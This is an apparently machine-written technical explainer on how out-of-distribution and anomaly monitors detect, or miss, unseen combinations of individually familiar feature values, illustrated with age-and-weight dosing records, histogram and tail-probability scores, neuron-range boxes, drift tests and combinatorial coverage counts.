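# Detecting new combinations of familiar features: what out-of-distribution monitors miss and what catches it

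## What it means for a combination to be new

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Developers fit a model to a set of examples and test it on other examples from the same source, so the accuracy they measure applies only to inputs of that kind. In use, the model returns an answer for any input. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a skin lesion classifier, which may receive a picture of a different skin condition or of no lesion at all. An input monitor is a program that runs beside the model, inspects each input and raises an alarm when it looks unfamiliar, so that a person or a fallback procedure can take over.

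Most monitors reduce the input to a single number and compare it with a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a statistical test on one example. The hypothesis is that the input x came from the training distribution P. The monitor computes a statistic φ(x) and rejects the hypothesis if φ(x) falls below a threshold k. φ can be any function of the input, and the choice of φ determines which kinds of unusual input the monitor can detect.

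Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that most work in the field concerns images. They define the task as detecting inputs from outside the training categories. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the usual broader division into semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the model never saw, and covariate shift, where the class is known but the style, domain or image quality differs. A new combination of familiar values fits neither category well, because it may belong to a known class and contain nothing that looks blurred or unfamiliar.

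### Ranges and combinations

A model that recommends drug doses from a patient's age and weight might be trained on records of patients aged 0 to 90 who weigh between 3 and 130 kg. It then receives the record of a 4-year-old whose recorded weight is 80 kg. The training data contain many 4-year-olds and many people who weigh 80 kg, but no 4-year-old near that weight. The weight scale on the World Health Organization's growth chart *Weight-for-height BOYS 2 to 5 years (percentiles)* stops at 28 kg.

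Age and weight are the features in this example. A *feature* is one measured or learned property of an input; in an image it might be a colour, or the activation of one neuron in the network. The *marginal distribution* of a feature gives how often each of its values occurs, ignoring the other features. The *joint distribution* gives how often values of several features occur together. In an invented training set of 1,000 patients the counts might be:

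| Age | 3 to under 30 kg | 30 to under 70 kg | 70 to 130 kg | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 180 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 10–17 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 120 |
| 18–90 | 0 | 380 | 300 | 680 |
| All ages | 190 | 500 | 310 | 1,000 |

The totals along the edges are the marginal distributions, and the nine inner cells are the joint distribution. Children under ten make up 20% of the records, and patients of 70 kg or more make up 31%. If age and weight were unrelated, about 62 records (0.20 × 0.31 × 1,000) would fall in the cell for children under ten who weigh 70 kg or more, but that cell is empty.

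The *support* of a distribution is the set of values, or combinations of values, that can occur. For age alone it runs from 0 to 90, and for weight alone from 3 to 130 kg. These two intervals span a rectangle, but the pairs that occur fill only a curved band inside it, which is low and narrow for infants and widens with age. The 4-year-old's record lies inside the rectangle but outside the band, so a monitor that checks age and weight separately does not flag it. The *support count* of an input is the number of training examples that share its combination of values, which is zero for this record.

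Aviation regulators have faced the same problem when defining the conditions in which a learned system may operate. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes that the range of one operating parameter may depend on the value of another, and calls these "correlated ranges".

### Four cases

A patient who is 97 years old or weighs 150 kg has a *new value*, one outside the training range, and a range check on that one feature is enough to catch it. A 4-year-old who weighs 80 kg is a *new combination* because both values occurred in training, but never together.

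A 15-year-old who weighs 75 kg is a *rare combination*. Ten training records, 1% of the total, fall in the same cell, so the model has had a little data to learn from. Whether a monitor should raise an alarm here depends on where someone sets the threshold.

The last case is a *familiar combination whose frequency has changed*. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for adolescent obesity while its adult wards happen to admit fewer heavy patients. Among the next 1,000 patients there are 60 heavy teenagers where there used to be 10, along with 50 fewer teenagers in the middle weight band, 50 more adults in that band and 50 fewer heavy adults. Every row and column total in the table stays the same. A heavy teenager's record also looks the same before and after the shift, so a monitor that judges inputs one at a time cannot detect the change. Only a comparison of many recent inputs with the training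 data would reveal it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) restates the underlying limit that perfect detection is in general impossible when the familiar and novel distributions have overlapping supports.

Whether an input counts as a new value, a new combination or familiar depends on which features are recorded and how finely. WHO's *Height-for-age BOYS 2 to 5 years (percentiles)* gives the median height of a boy of exactly four as 103.3 cm. At that height, a weight of 80 kg corresponds to a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of about 75. Adding body mass index to the features turns the new combination into a new value, which a plain range check can catch. If the hospital records age to the day and weight to the gram, almost every patient is a new combination. With the wide bands in the table, however,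 a 4-year-old of 35 kg falls in the same cell as large 9-year-olds and so counts as familiar.

### Unseen and impossible

The table has two cells that are empty for different reasons. It has no adults under 30 kg, but such adults exist, for instance among people with severe malnutrition, and a larger sample would eventually include one. Statisticians call this a *sampling zero* or random zero. A *structural zero* is a combination that cannot occur in the population. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) gives the example of a three-year-old at secondary school, and *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) gives the example of a deceased patient with a pulse.

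*Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019) defines the distinction using sets. Let X be all conceivable combinations, X_p those that appear in the population and X_s those that appear in the sample, so that X_s lies within X_p and X_p within X. Sampling zeros are the members of X_p that are missing from X_s, and structural zeros are the members of X that are missing from X_p. The designer of a monitor can list X and count X_s, but nobody can directly observe X_p, which is the set that matters. The paper also points out that calling a combination "impossible" is often too strong. For example, analysts may assume that children under 15 have no income to keep the problem manageable, though some children do earn money.

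The gap between X_s and X_p can be very large. In *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2025) merged three South Korean household travel surveys into 1,006,391 records, each with 13 attributes such as age, income band, home type and car ownership. They treated these records as a population and drew a random 5% sample. The sample contained only 11.7% of the attribute combinations in the full data, and those combinations covered 56.4% of the people. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports matching percentages and gives the combination counts, 30,820 out of 264,005.

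A monitor that raised an alarm on every full combination absent from the sample would flag about 44% of the people in the full data, all of whom are survey respondents. The rate is this high largely because the monitor matches all 13 attributes at once. The attributes have 70 categories in total, so there are at most 2,415 pairs of values, and a sample of 50,000 records can cover pairs much more thoroughly than full combinations.

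### What an alarm can mean

A record of a 4-year-old weighing 80 kg is most likely a typing error. Such errors are common enough to matter in medicine. *A validation of newly developed weight estimating tape for Korean pediatric patients* cites earlier studies that attribute more than 30% of dosing errors in children to mistakes about weight. Many of these mistakes show up only when two fields are checked together. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, a study of heart-failure records, plotted weight against height and found patients whose weight in kilograms exceeded their height in centimetres, in some cases apparently because the two fields had been swapped. It also found 16 patients with a body mass index below 10 and 180 with one above 70. These 196 probable errors made up 0.13% of visit records. The 4-year-old's body mass index would be about 75, so the same check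 would have caught that record.

Other alarms concern correct data from real patients. *Diagnostic and therapeutic odyssey of two patients* (Zorn, von Schnurbein and colleagues, 2020) describes a boy with a defect in the receptor for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. He weighed 25 kg at age two, and the weight losses recorded during his treatment imply about 33 kg at two years and nine months and about 47 kg at five and a half. A weight of 80 kg at age four would be much too high even for him, but a monitor that treated every unheard-of pair of age and weight as a mistake would have repeatedly rejected his correct weight.

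Children with less extreme measurements also trigger alarms. The ordering system in *Using a computerized provider order entry system* compares a child's weight with growth curves and warns the user if it is below the 3rd percentile or above the 97th. Growth curves give the usual weights for each age, so the system is checking the combination of age and weight. These cutoffs mean that about 6 in 100 children in the reference population fail the check. Distinguishing errors from valid extremes requires outside evidence, such as a second weighing. *Deriving Weight From Big Data*, which compares algorithms for cleaning weight records, acknowledges that it cannot establish that a presumed outlier is implausible without a gold standard.

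The remaining possibility is that the environment has changed. If a ward replaces its scales with a model that reports pounds, a 16 kg child's weight appears in the records as 35. One such record looks like a recording error, but thirty in a week suggest that the scales are the cause.

Whether a combination is new is a separate question from whether the model's answer is wrong. Suppose the right dose rises with weight up to a fixed maximum, and the model has learned that rule from its other patients. It may then give a correct dose for a child who really weighs 80 kg. If the child weighs 18 kg and somebody mistyped the figure, the same output could be a dangerous overdose, even though the model handled the numbers it received correctly. How often models fail on unseen combinations varies and has to be measured by experiment. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*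 (2022) shows how easily the two questions are confused in practice, because researchers use the same formula to grade detectors for both. For the first question, each test input is labeled by whether it is an outlier, and for the second, by whether the model misclassified it. A detector can score well with the first set of labels and poorly with the second.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to stranger inputs, and somebody tests it on 100 ordinary patients and 10 patients with new combinations. Nine of the ten score higher than every ordinary patient. The tenth scores higher than only 40 of the 100.

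*Recall* is the share of unusual inputs that the detector flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. With the threshold just above the highest score of any ordinary patient, recall is 90% and there are no false alarms. Catching the tenth unusual patient requires lowering the threshold below the scores of 60 ordinary patients, which raises recall to 100% and the false alarm rate to 60%.

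*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random unusual input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Here the detector ranks the two inputs correctly in 9 × 100 + 40 of the 1,000 possible comparisons, an AUROC of 94%. The AUROC is high despite the 60% false alarm rate because the one hard case counts for only a tenth of the average. Anyone who needs to catch nearly every unusual input must still accept the false alarms that come with catching the hard cases.

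Papers differ on which class they call positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ordinary inputs as positives, while *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats unusual inputs as positives. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the direction of the score is also reversed, but the popular "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" can change. With unusual inputs as positives, it is the false alarm rate at 95% recall. The detector above has to catch all ten unusual inputs to reach that recall, which gives a false alarm rate of 60%. With ordinary inputs as positives, it is the share of unusual inputs accepted when 95% of ordinary ones are accepted, which is 10% for the same detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found published work using each convention, and some papers that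 never state which they use.

They also measured how much AUROC can overstate a real detector's performance. ODIN, which scores an image by the highest class probability that a classifier assigns to it after some adjustments, reached an AUROC of 89.9% at distinguishing everyday objects and animals from photographs of house numbers. At a 5% false alarm rate, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers. A second detector, SNGP, had an AUROC of 99.1% on the same task and missed 5.0%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that benchmarks often pick a new threshold for each set of unusual images. In deployment, someone has to set a single threshold before knowing what will appear.

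Even a detector with SNGP's figures would be hard to use if unusual inputs were rare. AUROC does not depend on the ratio of unusual to ordinary inputs, which *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* counts as an advantage, but that ratio affects what share of the alarms are false. If one patient in 1,000 is unusual, then 100,000 patients include 100 unusual ones. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate flags 95 of them and 4,995 ordinary patients, so only about one alarm in 54 is correct.

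## Monitors that check each feature separately

A per-feature monitor scores each feature of an input using only that feature's value, then combines the scores. It stores only a short summary of each feature, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of features. An operator can also see at once which value caused an alarm. But every version described below either misses the record of the 4-year-old who weighs 80 kg or catches it only by flagging many ordinary patients too.

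### Ranges, schemas and z-scores

A range check stores the smallest and largest training value of each feature and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. Data engineers usually write these limits into a *schema*, a file that gives each column's data type, its permitted values and whether it may be empty. The validating program then checks each column separately. A schema can also contain rules across columns, such as "no patient under ten weighs more than 70 kg", but someone has to think of each rule in advance.

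A few corrupt training values can make a range too wide to be useful, so many monitors instead use the interval between two quantiles, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) includes such a check for a network that finds runways in images for landing aircraft. The monitor computes four properties of each image and tests whether each lies within its learned quantile interval.

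A z-score measures how far a value lies from the mean in units of the standard deviation: z = (x − μ)/σ. The common "three-sigma" rule raises an alarm when z is above 3 or below −3. Suppose patients in the invented hospital have a mean age of 37 with a standard deviation of 25, and a mean weight of 57 kg with a standard deviation of 26 kg, roughly matching the table of ages and weights. A 4-year-old who weighs 80 kg then has a z-score of −1.3 for age and 0.9 for weight, neither of which is near the limit. The rule also misses a 97-year-old (z = 2.4), whom a range check would catch.

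### Histogram scores

Means and standard deviations describe lopsided or many-peaked distributions poorly. Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, use a histogram of each feature instead. For a categorical feature they count how often each category occurs. For a numerical feature they cut the range into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of records, and they recommend the second kind for distributions with long tails. They scale every histogram so that its tallest bar has height 1 and then compute

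HBOS(x) = Σⱼ log(1 / histⱼ(xⱼ)),

where histⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of the bar into which feature j's value falls. A value in the tallest bar adds nothing to the score. With natural logarithms, a value in a bar one tenth as tall adds 2.3.

The age and weight bands of the invented hospital can serve as categories. The tallest age bar is for adults, with 680 records, and the tallest weight bar is the middle one, with 500. A child under ten therefore gets log(680/200) = 1.22 for age, and a weight of 70 kg or more gets log(500/310) = 0.48. The table gives each cell's score, with the number of training records in brackets.

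| Age | 3 to under 30 kg | 30 to under 70 kg | 70 to 130 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 2.19 (180) | 1.22 (20) | 1.70 (0) |
| 10–17 | 2.70 (10) | 1.73 (100) | 2.21 (10) |
| 18–90 | 0.97 (0) | 0.00 (380) | 0.48 (300) |

The 4-year-old who weighs 80 kg scores 1.70, while a small child of normal weight scores 2.19. A threshold low enough to flag the 80 kg child also flags 300 of the 1,000 training patients (all the teenagers and most of the children). Children and low weights are both uncommon in this hospital, and the score adds the two rarities together even though they usually occur together.

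Goldstein and Dengel describe HBOS as a combination of single-feature methods that cannot model dependencies between features, and they accept this limitation for speed. On a million records with 15 features, HBOS took 38 seconds, while Local Outlier Factor, which compares how crowded the area around a record is with the areas around its neighbours, took almost 24 hours. The limitation shows in their accuracy figures. On a dataset of pen-written digits where the outliers are unusual only by comparison with nearby records, HBOS reached an AUROC of 76.5%, against 98.5% for a method based on the distance to the nearest neighbours. *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (2025) also identifies HBOS's failure to capture interactions between features as a weakness.

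### Tail probabilities

A histogram ignores differences within a bin and requires choosing the number of bins. *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by using the empirical cumulative distribution function. For each feature, it computes the share of training records at or below the input's value (the left tail) and the share at or above it (the right tail). A smaller share means a more extreme value, so the method takes the negative logarithm of each share and sums over the features.

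The method computes three such sums. The first uses the left tail of every feature, and the second uses the right tail of every feature. In the third, the tail used for each feature depends on its skewness, meaning which side of the distribution has the longer tail. The outlier score is the largest of the three sums.

If 10% of the hospital's patients are aged four or younger and 20% weigh 80 kg or more, the 80 kg 4-year-old's age adds at most −log 0.10 = 2.3 to the ECOD score and the weight adds at most −log 0.20 = 1.6, for a total of at most 3.9. If 2% of patients are in their first year and 1% weigh 4 kg or less, a 4 kg newborn scores 3.9 + 4.6 = 8.5, more than twice as much, even though 4 kg is a normal weight for a newborn.

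Adding the logarithms of the tail shares is equivalent to multiplying the shares, and the product equals the joint probability only if the features are independent. Li and colleagues deliberately assume independence because estimating a joint distribution takes far more data as the number of features grows. They leave relations between features to future work.

Even so, ECOD had the highest average AUROC in their tests on 30 benchmark datasets. It averaged 82.5%, against 80.9% for the runner-up, isolation forest, which scores a record by how few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The kind of outlier in these datasets explains much of the result. In a set of breast cancer samples, where ECOD reached 99.4%, the "outliers" are the malignant samples, which make up 35% of the data and lie in the tail of at least one feature. In the Ionosphere dataset, where the outliers are mixed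 in with the normal records, ECOD reached 83.1%, against 92.7% for a nearest-neighbour method.

Li and colleagues argue that ECOD works on most datasets because an outlier is unlikely to resemble normal points in all dimensions. That may hold for diseased cells, but a new combination of familiar features resembles normal points in every feature by definition. Measuring how well a monitor detects such combinations requires test cases that break only the relations between features. The later discussion of distance and density scores covers these test cases.

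### COPOD and Sklar's theorem

*COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier detector by largely the same team, has a name that suggests it does more. It is based on copulas, the standard statistical tool for describing how variables depend on each other. A copula is the joint distribution of the features' ranks, where each value is ranked within the population from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.

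Sklar's theorem states that every joint distribution splits into its marginal distributions and a copula:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)).

Here F is the joint cumulative distribution, Fⱼ is the cumulative distribution of feature j alone, and C is the copula. If the marginals are continuous, only one C fits. Conversely, any copula combined with any set of marginals gives a valid joint distribution, so knowing the marginals completely does not constrain how the features depend on each other.

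Two features with ranks u and v are independent if their copula is C(u, v) = uv. If C(u, v) = min(u, v), the two ranks are always equal, and if C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0), they always add up to 1. An input with ranks 0.1 and 0.9 is unremarkable when the features are independent, impossible when the ranks are equal, and typical when they add up to 1. The marginal distributions are identical in all three cases, so a monitor that stores only marginals gives this input the same score each time.

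COPOD's derivation starts with a joint quantity, the share of training records whose ranks are *all* at or below those of the input. It then replaces this joint share with the product of the separate shares for each feature, which is valid only if the features are independent and removes the copula from the calculation. The final score is the largest of three sums of negative log tail shares, one for the left tails, one for the right tails and one for the tails chosen by skewness. ECOD uses the same formula, and both papers report an average AUROC of 82.5% on 30 benchmark datasets.

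Keeping the joint share would not have caught the 4-year-old either. The share of patients who are at most four and weigh at most 80 kg is 10%, because every patient that young weighs less than 80 kg. The share who are at least four and weigh at least 80 kg is 20%. Neither share is small. No patients are at most four and weigh at least 80 kg, though 2% would be if age and weight were independent. With d features there are 2^d such combinations of "at most" and "at least", and Li and colleagues call it impractical in the ECOD paper to consider them all when d is large.

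The published code departs from both papers' formulas. Li and Zhao, in *Unsupervised Outlier Detection Using Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions (ECOD)*, the module for the Python library PyOD, take the larger tail score of each feature first and add up afterwards. Their COPOD module, *Source code for pyod.models.copod*, compares the tail chosen by skewness with the mean of the two tails, keeps the larger for each feature, and again adds up. Both programs thus compute a plain sum of single-feature scores, which makes the argument below apply to them exactly, as long as all the inputs being compared go through in one batch. (The code recalculates the tail shares from the training data and the new batch together.)

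### Why recombined values pass

Swapping the second values of two training records, a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), gives two recombinations, (a₁, b₂) and (b₁, a₂). If the records are the ages and weights of a 4-year-old and an 80 kg adult, one recombination is a 4-year-old who weighs 80 kg.

A range check can never flag a recombination. The value a₁ lies between the smallest and largest training values of feature 1 because a is a training record, and b₂ lies within the range of feature 2 for the same reason. This holds for any number of features and donors. With 20 features and 1,000 training records, up to 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ different records can be assembled from them, and the range check would accept every one. A monitor that uses quantile intervals would also accept every record assembled from training records that pass it.

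For a score that adds up single-feature scores, s(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the guarantee is weaker. Writing out the terms shows that

s(a₁, b₂) + s(b₁, a₂) = s(a₁, a₂) + s(b₁, b₂),

because both sides contain the same four numbers. If the two originals score at or below the threshold t, the right side is at most 2t, and so the two recombinations cannot both exceed t. In the histogram table, a small child (2.19) and a heavy adult (0.48) add up to 2.67. So do the recombinations, a heavy child (1.70) and an adult under 30 kg (0.97). For longer records, x₁ and x₂ can stand for two groups of features instead of two single ones.

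For the same reason, the mean HBOS score across the 1,000 patients stays at 0.78 no matter which patient gets which weight. The same numbers move to different rows, so only the spread of the scores can change.

The identity does not apply to the ECOD formula as printed in the paper, because the formula takes the largest of three sums, and that maximum is not a sum of single-feature scores. Suppose two features move in opposite directions, so the training data contain low-high and high-low pairs, and both features have their longer tail on the same side. If each extreme value has a tail share of 1%, it adds 4.6 to any sum that counts its tail. Each of the three sums counts only one of the two extremes in a training pair, so the pair scores about 4.6. The recombinations low-low and high-high score 9.2 each, and a threshold of 7 flags both. But when features rise together, as age and weight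 do, ordinary extremes such as the newborn score high and broken pairs tend to score low.

The last step concerns alarm rates, for monitors that raise an alarm when any one feature fails its check. Let feature j alone fail on a share αⱼ of ordinary inputs. Now suppose the incoming data change so that the relations between the features break but every marginal distribution stays the same. Feature j still fails at the rate αⱼ, because that rate depends only on its marginal. The probability that at least one feature fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so

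alarm rate ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_d.

If each of 20 features fails its check on 0.05% of inputs, the monitor flags at most 1% of inputs, so at least 99% pass even if every input is a combination that never occurred in training. On ordinary data, the overall alarm rate is between 0.05%, if all 20 checks always fail together, and 1%, if no two ever do. Breaking the relations between features can only move the rate within that range.

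For monitors that sum per-feature scores, the fixed average gives a looser limit on how many inputs can be flagged. If the score is never negative, as in HBOS, a threshold at ten times the mean flags at most 10% of inputs, however strange the combinations.

### Where the proof stops

When two records below the alarm threshold swap values, their summed scores keep the same total, so the swap can push one record over the threshold but not both. Suppose each training record has one rare value worth 3 points and nine common values worth almost nothing, so that every record scores about 3. A record assembled from ten rare values scores 30 and sets off any sensible alarm, while the leftover common values form records that score near zero. Detectors that add up scores can therefore catch a recombination that gathers moderately rare values, even if none of those values would fail a check by itself.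 The alarm depends on how rare the values are, not whether they belong together, so a known syndrome that produces ten equally rare laboratory results at once would get the same score.

The proof also depends on the coordinates, meaning which numbers the monitor receives. For example, two thermometers in one tank might both read between 20 and 80 °C in training and never differ by more than 1 degree. Readings of 25 and 75 °C would pass a range check on each thermometer. If an engineer replaces the second reading with the difference between the two, the same input has a difference of 50 degrees, far outside the training range. The replacement adds no information, since anyone can calculate the second reading from the first and the difference. It turns a broken relation between two features into an extreme value of one feature, as body mass index did with the 4-year-old's record.

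Separate range checks on the new coordinates can still miss new combinations of them. If the thermometers agree exactly in cold water and drift 1 degree apart only near 80 °C, then a 1-degree difference at 25 °C is new, but range checks on temperature and difference accept it. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums of the features determine their joint distribution, so any shift in the joint distribution must change the distribution of at least one weighted sum. There are infinitely many weighted sums, however, and the raw features are only d of them. An engineer who knows which relation might break can add the right weighted sum to the monitor.

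### Ranges inside a neural network

Neural networks learn new coordinates during training. A neuron typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, so a network that receives both thermometer readings might contain a neuron whose activation depends on their difference. Training is not guaranteed to produce such a neuron, because it only reinforces what helps with the network's task.

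*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) applies range checks to these activations. The method runs a trained classifier on its training images and records the smallest and largest activation of each neuron in a few layers near the output. The ranges for a layer's neurons form a box with one dimension per neuron. Each class has its own boxes, built from the training images that the network classified correctly. When the network predicts a class for a new image, the monitor checks whether the activations lie in a box for that class. If they do not, it replaces the prediction with "do not know".

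The argument about range checks also applies to activations. If one box covers a class, any list of activations assembled from different training images of that class lies inside the box. A real image may not be able to produce such a list, because all the neurons in a layer process the same image and cannot vary independently. A new combination of visible properties may or may not push some neuron out of its range, and only an experiment can show how often it does.

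A more recent version, *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026), records a quantile interval for every monitored neuron and scores each input by how many neurons fall outside their intervals. On 12 tabular datasets with at least 30 features each, all three network sizes tested averaged an AUROC of at least 79%, while the best competing detector reached 76%. In a test with images, the method separated everyday photographs from astronomy pictures and optical illusions with an AUROC of 97%. The unusual images come from entirely different domains, so this result doesn't show whether the method detects new combinations.

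The count of out-of-range neurons is a sum of single-neuron scores, so the identity and the fixed average both apply to it. If the intervals cut off 1% of each neuron's values at each end, an ordinary input has on average 2% of its neurons out of range. Any shift that preserves each neuron's distribution leaves that average at 2%. Hinkamp and colleagues mention 10% of the neurons as an intuitive threshold, and at most a fifth of the inputs could reach it under such a shift.

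Researchers have also begun to replace neurons with features that are easier to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a list of features and sets all but the few most active ones to zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. This makes alarms easier to understand, but it could make scores computed one feature at a time less sensitive to new combinations. A neuron that mixes two concepts may take an unusual value when they first appear together, while separate features for the two concepts would both take familiar values.

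Splitting the training data into groups is a more direct remedy. Henzinger and colleagues found that one box per class is often too loose, so they divide each class into clusters of similar activations and draw a box around each cluster. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) contains an example with two neurons. One cluster spans 0.078 to 0.222 on the first neuron and 0.062 to 0.162 on the second, and another spans 0.69 to 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.71. A point at 0.15 on the first neuron and 0.65 on the second combines a value from the lower cluster with one from the upper cluster. A single box around all the data would contain this point, but neither of the smaller boxes does.

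Clusters catch swaps between groups but miss swaps within a group. In the hospital, separate boxes for children and adults would flag the 4-year-old who weighs 80 kg, but would accept a 4-year-old with the weight of a heavy 9-year-old. Such a monitor is no longer strictly per-feature, because the list of clusters is a rough description of the joint distribution. Adding clusters makes that description finer but causes more false alarms, until each training record has its own box and the monitor rejects almost everything new. Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with a set of German traffic signs that had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

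The resolution-box monitor also stores boxes around training inputs that the network misclassified. It can therefore flag some familiar inputs that the network is likely to get wrong, as well as inputs that are new.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace the yes-or-no check with a graded score. For each cluster of the predicted class, they count how many monitored values fall outside the cluster's box, and the smallest count is the score. An input scores zero only if all its monitored values fit the *same* cluster's box, so the score depends on which values occur together. However, a combination with one value that doesn't fit with the rest may still score only 1. On raw features, the heavy 4-year-old would score 1, because only the weight falls outside the children's box.

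Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which add limits on the sum and difference of every two neurons in a layer. This applies the thermometer remedy to all pairs at once. On handwritten digits, boxes in four layers detected more novelties than octagons in one layer, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. But the boxes covered three more layers, and the novelties were digits the network had never learned, so the comparison doesn't show whether limits on pairs are worth the extra computation for detecting new combinations of familiar values. Counts of pairs address that question more directly.

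### Drift tests on batches

Many teams also compare recent batches of data with the training data, often one feature at a time, to catch changes that no single input reveals. For a numerical feature, they might use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. For a categorical feature, they might use a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones.

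Each of these tests uses a single column of the batch. If a software fault shuffled the weight column, so that patients were assigned each other's weights, every test statistic would stay the same. A larger batch would not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of marginal distributions that have not changed.

Testing each feature separately can discard a lot of evidence. When the hospital's new obesity clinic brought in six times as many heavy teenagers, the totals for the age bands and the weight bands did not change, so a chi-square test on either gives a statistic of 0. The same test on the seven combinations of age and weight band that had training records, with the training shares as the expected values, gives 290. By chance alone, that statistic would exceed 12.6 in only one batch in 20. Anyone who can choose the inputs can deliberately evade the separate tests by building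 a record or a whole batch from values that are each common in training.

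## Counting pairs and larger combinations

A monitor that stores how often values occurred together can flag the 4-year-old who weighs 80 kg with a single lookup. In the invented hospital's table of ages and weights, the count for children under ten who weigh 70 kg or more is 0, so the monitor flags any record that falls there. That table covers one pair of features, but real inputs have many features and therefore many such tables. The number of tables causes most of the method's difficulties.

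### Support counts

Let x be an input and S a set of features, such as {age, weight}. The support count of x on S is the number of training rows that agree with x on every feature in S:

c_S(x) = number of training rows r with rⱼ = xⱼ for all j in S.

To build a monitor of order t, the designer first divides every numerical feature into bins, because exact values rarely repeat. For every set of t features, a program then counts how many training rows have each combination of values. When an input arrives, the program looks up the counts for the input's combinations and raises an alarm if any count is below a threshold τ.

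With τ = 1, the monitor flags only combinations that never occurred in training. In the hospital, these are children of 70 kg or more and adults under 30 kg. With τ = 11, it also flags teenagers at both ends of the weight scale, who make up 20 of the 1,000 training patients. Each alarm lists the features that caused it, so an operator knows to check the age and weight fields.

Adding a feature to S cannot raise the count, since the rows must then agree on one more value. A monitor of order 3 therefore catches everything that a monitor of order 2 catches at the same threshold. For the same reason, every larger combination that contains an unseen pair is also unseen, which complicates any score that adds up missing combinations. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score of this kind, which adds 1/t for every combination of order t,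 up to 6, that is in the input but absent from the reference data. If an input with six features has one unseen pair, it also has 4 unseen triples, 6 quadruples, 4 quintuples and 1 sextuple. Its score is 4.3, of which the pair itself contributes 0.5.

Katragadda and colleagues use the score to choose which records people should label next, and they did not test it as an alarm. Multiplying the score by the model's uncertainty gave the best result in six trials, and a standard method based on the uncertainty of several models gave the best result in seven.

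### Coverage of a whole dataset

Software testers have long counted combinations for a different purpose. A program with many settings has too many full configurations to test, so testers choose a smaller set of tests in which every pair or triple of settings occurs at least once. *Combinatorial coverage* measures how close a set of tests comes to that goal. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it for a dataset D as

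CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|,

where D_t is the set of combinations of order t that occur in D, and U_t is the set of all valid ones.

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) illustrates the formula with the four training animals in this table. This report adds the three new animals.

| Data | Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
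| Training | Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Training | Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Training | Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Training | Owl | No | No | Woods |
| New | Penguin | No | No | Ocean |
| New | Echidna | Yes | No | Woods |
| New | Bear | Yes | Yes | Woods |

Three features with two values each form 3 pairs of features, and each pair has 4 combinations of values, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs of values. The training animals include 10 of them, so the coverage of order 2 is 10/12, or 0.83. No training animal both has hair and lays eggs, and none both lays eggs and lives in the ocean.

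Coverage compares a dataset with everything that could occur. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure that compares two datasets with each other. The *set difference combinatorial coverage* of new data B relative to training data A is the share of combinations in B that are absent from A:

SDCC_t(B, A) = |B_t \ A_t| / |B_t|.

The new animals contain 8 different pairs. Two are absent from training, the egg-laying ocean animal (penguin) and the hairy egg-layer (echidna), so the measure of unfamiliar pairs in the new data is 2/8 = 0.25. In the reverse direction, 4 of the 10 training pairs are absent from the new animals, which gives 0.40. This reverse figure can be high even if every new input is familiar, because it counts only training pairs that are missing from the new data.

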